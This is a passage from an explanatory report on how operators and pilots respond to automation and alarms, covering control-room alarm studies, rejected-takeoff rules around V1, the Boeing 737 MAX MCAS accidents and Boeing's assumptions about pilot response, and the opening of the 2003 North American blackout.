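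Each participant faced three faults, and only the last produced an alarm flood. During the flood, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field repaired the cooling system. The group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than the group without (*p* = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer. Putting the procedures on screen made no clear difference to errors. With the AI assistant, participants reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler scenarios, but in the flood the assistant's only statistically significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

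The benefit of filtering is plausible, though the error result is weak on its own. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two would probably reach that level of significance by chance. Seven did, which suggests filtering changed something. The study found no clear benefit from the AI assistant in the flood, but with 21 people in each of the last two groups, it could easily have missed a moderate one. Experienced operators might respond differently to both kinds of help.

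Digital control rooms have replaced many of the lights and dials of 1979 with screens, which can also mislead operators. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025 and found interface problems in 22 of them. In one, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve meant closed when it meant open, and so carried out the wrong step of a procedure. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had caused much the same confusion.

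Departures from procedure or faulty procedures appeared in 19 of the 22 events with interface problems (86%) and in 27 of the other 37 (73%). With a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The records also include only events serious enough for plants to report, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators notice a confusing display and recover without trouble.

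Xiao and colleagues followed this with an experiment in which six graduate students carried out 518 checks of plant readings on a simulator. The researchers had planted traps such as nearly identical labels, and the students made 22 errors, six of them by confusing similar names or codes. All five scenarios contained traps, so the students' error rate without them is unknown.

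## Rejected takeoffs: a stopping rule with a deadline

A pilot whose aircraft develops a fault late in the takeoff run has a second or two to respond, whereas British regulators want nuclear operators to have 30 minutes. Airlines therefore make most of the decision before the aircraft moves.

*Rejecting* a takeoff means abandoning it while the aircraft is still on the runway. How the crew should respond to a fault depends mainly on the aircraft's speed when they notice it. The critical speed is *V1*, which varies between takeoffs.

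| Speed | What the crew do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Up to about 80 or 100 knots | Stop for any failure or warning |
| From there to V1 | Stop only for an engine failure or fire, or if the aircraft may be unsafe to handle |
| After V1 | Continue, unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly |

According to van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, airlines end the first range at different speeds, from 70 to 100 knots (about 80 to 115 miles an hour). When the aircraft reaches its airline's limit, the pilot who is not flying calls out the speed and the pilot flying must answer. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* explains that this exchange also checks that the two airspeed instruments agree and that the pilot flying has not become incapacitated.

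### Where V1 comes from

According to the pilot guide in *Takeoff Safety*, training material that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, produced with the industry, V1 is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still finish on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue the takeoff and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

Manufacturers work out the stopping limit from flight tests, and adjust it for such things as wind and slope. A simplified version with constant acceleration and braking shows the principle:

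runway needed = *V*²/2*a* + *Vt* + *V*²/2*d*

Here *V* is the speed when the stop begins, *a* is the acceleration up to that point, *t* is the time allowed for getting the aircraft ready to brake, and *d* is the deceleration afterwards. An aircraft that gains 4 knots a second, takes 2 seconds to get ready and then loses 6 knots a second needs about 7,365 feet to reach 140 knots and stop: 4,135 feet speeding up, 473 feet getting ready and 2,757 feet braking. On a runway of exactly that length, 140 knots is the highest speed from which it can stop. With weaker brakes that slow it by only 5 knots a second, that limit falls to 135 knots.

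Extra weight lowers the highest speed from which an aircraft can stop on the runway and raises the lowest speed from which it can continue the takeoff with a failed engine. The aircraft is at its maximum weight for that runway when the two speeds are equal. Crews usually get the V1 calculated for this balance point.

To reject a takeoff, a pilot must decide before V1 and already be starting to stop at that speed. Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", a name the FAA guide considers misleading. The calculation allows at least one second before V1 for recognising the problem. The time allowed after V1 covers only applying the brakes, closing the throttles and raising the speedbrakes (panels on the wings).

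Suppose a fire warning comes on in the example aircraft at 136 knots, one second before V1. A pilot who responds in one second begins the stop at 140 knots and comes to rest at the end of the runway about 25 seconds later. A pilot who takes three seconds begins the stop at 148 knots, with almost 500 feet less runway left, and runs off the end at more than 75 knots.

V1 is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct. A DC-10 rejected a takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 and overran because its brakes failed at 36% of the design requirement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Brake Performance of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10-30/40* that the manufacturer had used only new brakes for certification. Water on the runway or a burst tyre can also lengthen a stop. The NTSB's *Continental Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-10-10, N68045* (1979) describes a crew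 at Los Angeles who heard a loud noise, rejected the takeoff just before their V1 of 156 knots and still overran. Crews can also start with the wrong V1. The FAA's safety alert *Reducing the Risk of Runway Excursions During Takeoff* warns that errors in calculating takeoff performance make an aircraft more likely to leave the runway.

### Why the crew need no diagnosis

A pilot, unlike the operator in the resin plant, can see the point of no return approaching on the airspeed indicator and has a colleague who calls out "V one". This makes it possible to decide in advance how much evidence a stop requires at each moment during the takeoff.

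The consequences of a false stop get worse throughout the takeoff run. The FAA guide describes some rejected takeoffs that ended without injury. One crew stopped at 5 knots when a warning horn sounded, reset a control and took off. Another stopped at 90 knots for a horn and had to wait for the brakes to cool. A third stopped at 155 knots after a bird strike, and the brakes got so hot that most of the tyres deflated. Stopping from 140 knots involves shedding about three times as much energy as stopping from 80.

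Below 80 knots, a weak sign of trouble is reason enough to stop. At 130 knots, the sign has to indicate a problem that would make flying dangerous. The pilot does not have to find the cause in either case. A fire warning at 130 knots may come from a faulty sensor, but the crew stop anyway and let mechanics investigate.

After V1 the same reasoning favours continuing. Airliners can take off with one engine out, so a crew that continues has time to diagnose the fault in the air. The margins for continuing are fairly wide. If an engine fails two seconds before V1 instead of one second, and the crew continues on a runway with no length to spare, the aircraft still crosses the far end at a height of 15 to 30 feet. With all engines running, it would cross at about 150 feet.

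The aircraft's computers help the crew by suppressing warnings that the crew should not act on. Van Es says most modern aircraft suppress many system warnings from about 80 knots until they have climbed to 1,500 feet, so a warning that does appear during this period is significant.

The weak part of the rule is its exception for an aircraft that is unsafe to fly, because the crew must then diagnose the problem after all, at the worst moment. At Frankfurt in 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw two buzzards over the runway and heard a bang. He believed birds had damaged two engines and rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, beyond V1. Only one engine had taken in a bird. He had to steer the aircraft onto soft ground to avoid the equipment beyond the end of the runway.

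### Who may call the stop

On an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flying, but many airlines allow only the captain to call and carry out a rejected takeoff, even when the first officer is flying. Procedures for handing over control also differ. If the captain works the throttles on every takeoff, the first officer only has to hand over the steering.

A 1992 Boeing simulator study strongly influenced the captain-only policy. In it, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called and performed the stop. Van Es had doubts about the study because only six trials tested that arrangement, all in a simulated 737, with an experienced Boeing captain playing the first officer. An airline later tested a large group of its pilots, including first officers, and Boeing became more confident in its advice. The airline's test is better evidence, but the policy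 still loses seconds, because a first officer who is flying must hand over control when there is no time for it.

Something like this happened at New York's LaGuardia airport in September 1989. According to Flight Safety Foundation (1991), the first officer was taking off from a wet runway in a Boeing 737 when the aircraft drifted left, and the captain corrected it with the nosewheel steering. The crew then heard a bang and a rumbling noise. The captain took over and rejected the takeoff, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into Bowery Bay, and two passengers died. The FAA guide describes what is evidently the same accident and adds that nobody had called out the speeds. The stop began 5 knots above V1.

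Writing a list of reasons to stop is also harder than it looks. When a manufacturer asked a man named Runik to write its go/no-go guidance, he was reluctant at first because "there are too many fingers in the decision" (AINonline, 2015).

### What the accident record shows

Rejected takeoffs are rare, and dangerous ones are much rarer. The FAA guide counts about 430 million takeoffs by Western-built jets through 2003 and estimates that crews rejected 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000. Van Es, using pilots' reports, puts the rate at one in 1,800. Both found that most rejections happen at low speed. In the FAA data, more than 75% began at 80 knots or less, and these almost never ended in an accident.

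Ninety-seven rejected takeoffs ended in an overrun that was an accident or could easily have been one. More than 400 people died in these overruns. Only about 2% of rejections (2,900) began above 120 knots. If nearly all the overruns came from that group, about one in thirty high-speed rejections overran the runway.

Of the 97 overruns, 55% followed a stop that began after V1. According to the FAA guide, about 52% followed an unnecessary stop, because the aircraft could have continued. These two groups overlap. Only about a fifth of the crews stopped because of an engine failure or engine warning. The rest reacted to problems such as burst tyres, vibration, noises and warning lights. In one case, the copilot's side window came open at 4 knots above V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, hit a blast fence and tore open a wing, which caught fire.

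Most of the overruns happened on runways longer than the aircraft needed for its weight, so starting the stop late was only part of the problem. Some crews braked gently at first because there seemed to be plenty of runway, then found the last stretch slippery.

The guide reports virtually no airline flights in which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft then could not. The contrast with rejected takeoffs is striking but not quite fair, because analysts judged the stops afterwards, knowing what had failed, while the crews knew only that they had heard a bang.

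Van Es's figures are more recent and cover only rejections that began after V1. They include 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008, some involving turboprops. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The study compared the years before and after 1994 because the industry had released its training material in 1993.

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew should have continued | 51% | 44% |
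| Crew were right to stop | 33% | 32% |
| Unclear | 16% | 24% |
| Crew decided before V1 but acted after it | 17% | 11% |

The number of such events per takeoff fell by about 25%, but better tyres and engines may account for that. With the unclear cases excluded, the share in which crews should have continued hardly changed, from 60% in the first period to 58% in the second, so the fall from 51% to 44% with those cases included is weak evidence of better judgment. The percentages are also a poor guide to late rejections in general, since one that ended safely on the runway would often not have counted as a serious incident.

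Reaction times help to explain why training achieved so little. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. In 14% of cases, the crew took more than two seconds to call out the failure, and in 35%, the pilot took more than two seconds to react to the call. In five real accidents that van Es lists, the total time from recognition to action ranged from 0.8 to 4 seconds. A simulator experiment at Cranfield found that pilots reacted faster as speed increased, but slowed down close to V1, when they had the least time to spare.

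### Pilot or computer in the last seconds

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used probability theory to ask whether a computer should make the decision instead. Inagaki (2003) summarises the model in *Adaptive Automation*. A sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but some alerts are false. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and act. A bird strike or a burst tyre can resemble an engine failure, so the pilot may misjudge the alert or be unable to tell whether it is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation, and the best arrangement is the one with the lowest expected loss after an alert.

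An invented example shows why speed matters in such a model. Suppose one alert in five is false and a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit. A computer that stops for every alert loses 0.2 units per alert on average. A pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates over one alert in twenty. Far below V1, there is enough runway left that hesitating does no harm, so the pilot does better than the computer. Just before V1, hesitating leads to a late stop. If a late stop counts as a loss of 50 units, the pilot loses 2.5 units per alert on average, and the computer does far better.

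Inagaki proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

The model also gave reason to think that pilots could keep authority throughout if the cockpit gave them better help. When an "Engine Failure" message appears, pilots have to work out whether to stop (before V1) or go (after it), and they sometimes get this wrong. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) compared this message with a display that showed "Go" or "Abort", and found the direct instruction more effective. However, "Abort" may be right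 at one moment and dangerous a second later, and the researchers thought this could affect pilots' trust. They therefore proposed a display that showed how long the advice would remain valid.

Inagaki reports that in experiments with the same colleagues, decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between person and machine than when the pilot only had an improved display. The chapter does not give the size of the difference, so the result supports the idea that a computer would add safety but does not show how much.

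A simpler way to deal with hesitation is to choose a default in advance. The FAA guide suggests that a captain might tell the crew before takeoff that if they are unsure about an engine failure 5 knots before V1, the takeoff will continue. In the invented example, suppose that continuing with a failed engine loses 2 units. A pilot who hesitates over one alert in twenty and then always continues loses 0.1 per alert on average, half as much as the computer. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on what pilots do when they are unsure, and a prepared default can change that without new equipment.

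Inagaki's model is also limited to engine failures, which caused only about a fifth of the overruns in the FAA record. A computer would have to assess vibrations and odd noises as well, or leave most of the hard cases to the pilot. Always continuing the takeoff after V1 would sometimes be fatal, because an aircraft whose nose will not lift cannot take off at any speed. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as a case where stopping after V1 was right.

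Mistakes by an automatic system would also do more damage than mistaken advice. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed this for cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Automatic braking prevents more collisions than a warning does, because drivers may ignore the warning. But a false warning is mostly a nuisance, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. An unnecessary automatic stop in an aircraft travelling at 135 knots would be much worse.

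Pilots might also come to depend on the computer. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005), 20 students each completed 17 trials with a car's automatic cruise control. From the fourth trial to the tenth, they received an alert whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. In the eleventh, the alert failed to appear, and the students reacted significantly later. Students are a poor stand-in for airline crews, but this is the kind of dependence that Bainbridge warned about. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, also acknowledged that people might not accept a machine that takes over their decisions.

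Engineers have had more success with aids that leave the decision to the pilot. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994) describes a display that helps pilots monitor the takeoff and decide whether to abandon it. Many airliners have automatic brakes that apply full pressure as soon as the pilot closes the throttles above about 85 or 90 knots. In simulator tests, aircraft using these brakes stopped with more runway remaining on average than with manual braking alone, even though few pilots let the brakes work for more than a few seconds before taking over.

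## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: assumed and actual pilot response

The pilots of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 had to stop an automatic system that neither their manuals nor their training had mentioned. The same system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing had judged the system acceptably safe partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it at once.

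### How one sensor kept pushing the nose down

Pilots can raise or lower an airliner's nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail. *Trim* moves the stabiliser, the whole horizontal tail surface, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without the pilot holding the column. On the 737, switches on the control wheel trim the aircraft with an electric motor. Pilots can also turn a trim wheel by hand, and two cut-off switches disconnect the motor.

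The larger engines of the MAX tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, the original version worked like this:

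1. While the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS monitored the angle of attack, using a single sensor.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. One such movement could last about ten seconds.
3. Once the angle had fallen, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the angle still seemed too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

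On both accident aircraft, the left sensor gave a false high reading that lowering the nose could not correct, so MCAS never reached the third step and kept repeating the fourth. Pressing the trim switches briefly was a particularly bad response because it reset MCAS without undoing much of its nose-down trim.

The same reading also affected other equipment. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the captain's instruments began to disagree with the first officer's, which set off one warning for airspeed and another for altitude. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, ran for most of each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, a light also indicated a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. The Ethiopian crew got a caution about ice protection. None of these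 warnings were about the trim. The stick shaker started between one and two minutes before MCAS did, so both crews were already busy with something else when the stabiliser began to move.

An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have been more useful. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing meant every MAX to have one. By mistake, the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the aircraft entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next software update.

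### Three crews with the same fault

A third crew had the same fault and landed safely. They flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta as flight 043, the day before it crashed as flight 610. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why the flight 043 crew could handle the fault when the next crew could not.

The figures for the Ethiopian flight in the table come mainly from EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau.

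| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the left sensor | about 21° | about 21° | up to 59° |
| MCAS activations | several | more than 20 | 4, one of them with the trim cut off |
| Use of the cut-off switches | for most of the flight | none | for about 2½ minutes |
| Time from stick shaker to landing or crash | about 1½ hours | about 11 minutes | about 5 minutes |
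| Deaths | 0 | 189 | 157 |

When the stick shaker started on Lion Air 043, the captain held the nose up and kept takeoff power. He handed the controls to the first officer, compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. KNKT thought he may have known that mechanics had just replaced the left sensor. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that it was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain then cut off the electric trim.

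He later switched it back on. The nose dropped again, so he switched it off and left it off. This showed that the cut-off worked, but not what was wrong. The crew trimmed by hand and carried on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active, a decision KNKT called highly unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights since 2001 in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after takeoff. Only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

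The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and the pressure light in the aircraft's log. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought was a side effect of the airspeed problem, and did not mention that he had cut off the trim. Someone returned the cut-off switches to normal after landing. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft. The replacement sensor, which had read 21° too high since it was installed, stayed in place.

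The crew of Flight 043 stopped the automated system before they knew the cause, and nobody diagnosed the fault afterwards. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces part of KNKT's list of contributing factors, which includes the missing log entries because they deprived both the mechanics and the next crew of information. Stopping a system without later diagnosing the fault only postpones the problem, and whoever restarts the system needs to know that someone had to stop it.

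The next morning, the crew of Lion Air 610 concentrated on the airspeed warning. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the first steps of the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not respond, and later asked which steps the captain meant. He took more than three and a half minutes from the first request to find the checklist and begin reading it, although the index on the handbook's cover listed it.

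Working faster might not have helped the crew much. The checklist called for comparing the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was steady and in trim, but MCAS kept it from being either. The indicators also differed by only about 15 knots, less than the 20-knot difference that would have counted as unreliable. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, kept giving it new headings.

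Meanwhile, the captain was countering MCAS by trimming the nose up each time it went down, usually for several seconds. He seems not to have identified the fault as runaway trim, but his response worked for as long as he kept making it. Each long press on the trim switches gave the crew a little more time, so the time available on this flight was not fixed.

About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records no briefing about the trim. In the last 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down for about 24 seconds in all, while the first officer trimmed it nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force and twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking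 to a controller, answered that it was OK.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, pilots had more information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, cut off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

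The left sensor failed just after takeoff. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which took part in the inquiry, reported that tests by the sensor's manufacturer left an impact, most likely with a bird, as the only explanation. EAIB reported that witnesses had found no bird remains. Whatever the cause, the crew needed to stop the trim, and they did so 38 seconds after MCAS first moved it. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested the cut-off twice, and the captain agreed.

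### Why cutting off the trim did not make the aircraft safe

The switches disconnected the motor but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 when MCAS began. After the first activation, the captain had trimmed up for only two seconds. A later nine-second trim input had reversed the second activation but not the rest of the first. To keep the nose from dropping, the crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

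The cut-off had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. On the previous 737 model, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and another disconnected the pilots' trim, so a crew could in principle stop the automatic trim and keep their own. On the MAX, either switch cut off both.

The pilots could now move the stabiliser only with the trim wheel. The first officer tried it and said within a few seconds that it was not working. Air flowing over the tail resists the movement of the stabiliser, and this resistance increases with speed and when the pilots pull hard on the elevators. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft had passed its speed limit of 340 knots and settled between 360 and 375 knots.

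FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* reports that later tests found situations in which pilots struggled to trim the aircraft by hand or could not do so. A forum summary of an Aviation Week article, *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, describes one simulator session. It began at 10,000 feet and 250 knots with the stabiliser at 2 units, and the crew could not move the trim wheel. To recover, they stopped pulling, let the nose fall to take the load off the tail, turned the wheel, and then pulled up again, losing 8,000 feet. This is a second-hand account of one session, but flight 302 was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when its crew cut off the trim.

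Shortly after the captain said they could not pitch up enough, the crew switched the electric trim back on. They tried unsuccessfully to engage the autopilot and briefly pressed the trim switches twice. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began.

The crew broke the FAA's instruction by turning the trim back on, but obeying it would have left them in an aircraft they could barely hold level. It would have been better to hold the trim switches until the load on the column had gone and only then cut off the motor. MCAS could not act while a pilot was pressing the switches. Judging by the trim rates recorded on flight 610, the stabiliser would have needed roughly another 15 seconds to return to 4.6 units. The FAA directive mentioned that pilots could relieve the load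 this way before using the cut-off, but did not make it a step of the procedure.

Stopping an automated system is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. If the automation has already moved something to a dangerous position, switching the automation off may leave it there, and in this design doing so also removed the best tool for moving it back.

### Where the three seconds came from

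American rules require manufacturers to classify each possible failure by the severity of its effects. More severe failures must be rarer, and the design must include more protection against them. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant reduced control or extra work for the crew. The two more severe classes were "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

That rating depended on what pilots would do. NTSB listed four of Boeing's assumptions:

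- Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the controls, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions to reduce it.
- They would carry out the emergency steps they had memorised.

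Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA's guide to flight testing, for example, allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. The commonly cited figure of three seconds comes from another part of the guidance. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within that time to any change in flight conditions.

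Boeing tested the assumptions about pilot response in an engineering simulator. It made the stabiliser move as far and as fast as MCAS could, and assessed how pilots dealt with the result. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose go down. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for lower speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after that change, and its classification stayed the same.

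Boeing told the NTSB that the tests examined how pilots responded to MCAS, regardless of what had triggered it. The NTSB identified this as the weakness. Because nobody simulated a faulty sensor, the test pilots had no stick shaker or disagreement messages and faced a single problem with clear signs. The airline crews had to find the same problem among several others.

Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts. It stopped after about ten seconds, or as soon as the pilots trimmed against it, and a pilot could easily think the trouble was over. After a pause, it could start again. The 737 also has an older automatic function that turns the trim wheel in ordinary flight, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself.

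The flight records allow a rough check of the three-second figure. The captain first trimmed against the movement about 11 seconds after it began on Lion Air 610, and after about 14 seconds on Ethiopian 302. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, which had assumed that pilots would first pull on the column, and both captains could do that sooner. The Ethiopian captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force by the end of the first activation. Boeing's next assumption, that a pilot who felt such a force would promptly trim it away, failed more clearly.

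### What simulators say about surprise

There was already reason to doubt a three-second limit. In the Qantas study of engine failures just before V1, pilots often took more than two seconds merely to react to a colleague's call, even though they faced a single clear failure at a point in the flight when pilots watch for trouble.

The MAX crews had several warnings at once. According to a 2005 NASA review of research and accident data by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, which the NTSB cited, competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. The NTSB saw a similarity to Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. A series of failure messages had not helped that crew identify the fault or choose a procedure.

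Simulator sessions for the Ethiopian inquiry are good evidence that the aircraft was controllable, but weak evidence of what a surprised crew would do. According to BEA, the crews found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed when MCAS pushed the nose down, though they recognised that this was uncommon in normal flight. If it is instinctive, the accident crews responded unusually. But the simulator crews knew they were safe and presumably expected MCAS to activate.

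HeraldNet reported a suggestion that such tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. That would help, but it would not have been enough here, because regular pilots tested with a moving stabiliser and no other warnings would still have had an easier task than the accident crews.

The method had known weaknesses long before the MAX. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and criticized the less formal methods in use. The FAA guidance that let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately dated from 1988 and was still in place when Boeing assessed MCAS.

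### Whether trained crews should have coped

The case against the pilots has some merit. They were supposed to know the long-standing procedure for a runaway stabiliser by heart, and it did not require knowledge of MCAS. The crew of flight 043 used it successfully. The captain of flight 610 controlled the aircraft for minutes with the trim switches alone. KNKT found that the first officer's difficulties with checklists and aircraft handling had already appeared in his training records and had persisted despite extra briefings.

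BEA made a similar case about flight 302. EAIB had named only MCAS as the probable cause, and BEA asked it to append a dissenting comment. In BEA's view, the problems began before MCAS activated. The crew left out most of the stall procedure and all of the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot when he should have left it off. He never reduced thrust, which increased the forces on the column and the trim wheel. BEA also criticised the airline for sending the new information about MCAS through an electronic document system that could not check whether pilots had read and understood it.

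Much of this is convincing. The Ethiopian aircraft would have been easier to hold at a lower speed, but if the simulator account is right, the crew might not have been able to move the trim wheel even at 250 knots. BEA also described the first officer as overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, yet he proposed the cut-off.

The NTSB's reply holds even if the crews flew badly, because a design has to limit the consequences of human error, and Boeing's assessment had assumed that errors would not happen. On all three flights, including the one that landed, the pilots responded differently from one another and from the assumptions. The crew that landed let several activations pass before using the cut-off, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in remarks published by Flight Safety Foundation that "we have found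 a gap" between the certification assumptions and the crews' actual experience.

The proportion of crews who fail to cope matters more to a designer than the question of blame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor fault sets off the system once in 100,000 flights. There will be one crash in 100 million flights if one crew in 1,000 fails to cope, but one in 300,000 if one crew in three fails. There were too few accidents to establish the true proportion, but it was clearly not close to zero. Better training might have reduced it, but Boeing could not count on that training for a system it had left out of the manual.

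### The redesign and the later rules

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software, revised procedures and simulator training for pilots. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS.

MCAS now compares both sensors and does not operate if they differ by 5.5° or more. Two sensors are not enough to show which one is wrong, but turning MCAS off is a safe response to any disagreement because the aircraft flies safely enough without it. The system therefore stops itself without a diagnosis, which spares the pilots from having to stop it.

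MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so a persistent false reading can no longer trigger it repeatedly. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. This limit is the most important if the other two fail, because the crew can keep control without understanding what is happening.

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA extended beyond the MAX. They included rechecking the assumptions behind other airliners, developing tested methods for predicting how pilots respond, and requiring diagnostic aids that direct a crew to the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once.

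Congress addressed part of this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which called for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond but did not replace the three-second figure with another. A fixed figure would probably have repeated the mistake, since response time depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. In 2022 Congress also required the MAX to have a further check on the angle-of-attack reading and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The timetable was tied to certification of the MAX 10, the largest version.

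The FAA's revised rules on system safety assessments took effect in September 2024. They require aircraft to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and designs to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. Whether the rules prevent another failure like that of MCAS depends largely on the tests behind each assessment, and on whether those tests include all the alarms the fault would set off.

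## The North American blackout of 2003: an unused power to cut demand

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software used by the operators of northern Ohio's power grid stalled, and nothing on their screens showed it. They received no alarms for an hour and a half, and in that time their company, FirstEnergy, lost three major power lines. The operators had the authority to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but they never used it. Shortly after 4 p.m., the failures spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power.

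### Why power lines fail one after another

When a power line disconnects, the electricity it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. The extra current heats those lines, so the metal expands and they sag. If a line sags into a tree, current flows through the tree to the ground, and a *relay*, a device that monitors the line, disconnects it. The remaining lines then carry even more current, and the voltage falls. A badly overloaded line can also give a relay much the same readings as a short circuit, so the relay may disconnect a line that has touched nothing.

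*Load shedding* interrupts this cascade. Operators or automatic equipment deliberately disconnect some customers so that the lines into an area carry less power. Switching off the whole grid would cause the blackout that operators want to prevent, so the nearest thing to a safe state is a grid with few enough customers for its lines to support.

### An hour of missed signs

The American and Canadian governments set up a joint inquiry the next day. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) puts the last chance to prevent the cascade at 16:05:57, when FirstEnergy lost a fourth major line, Sammis-Star. The times in the table count down to that moment. AEP was a neighbouring power company, and PJM was the organisation that oversaw AEP's part of the grid.

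| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | They did not notice | 112 |
| 14:32 | AEP calls about a line that briefly disconnected | They had no alarm, so they dismissed the call | 94 |
| 15:05 | First major line fails | They did not notice | 60 |
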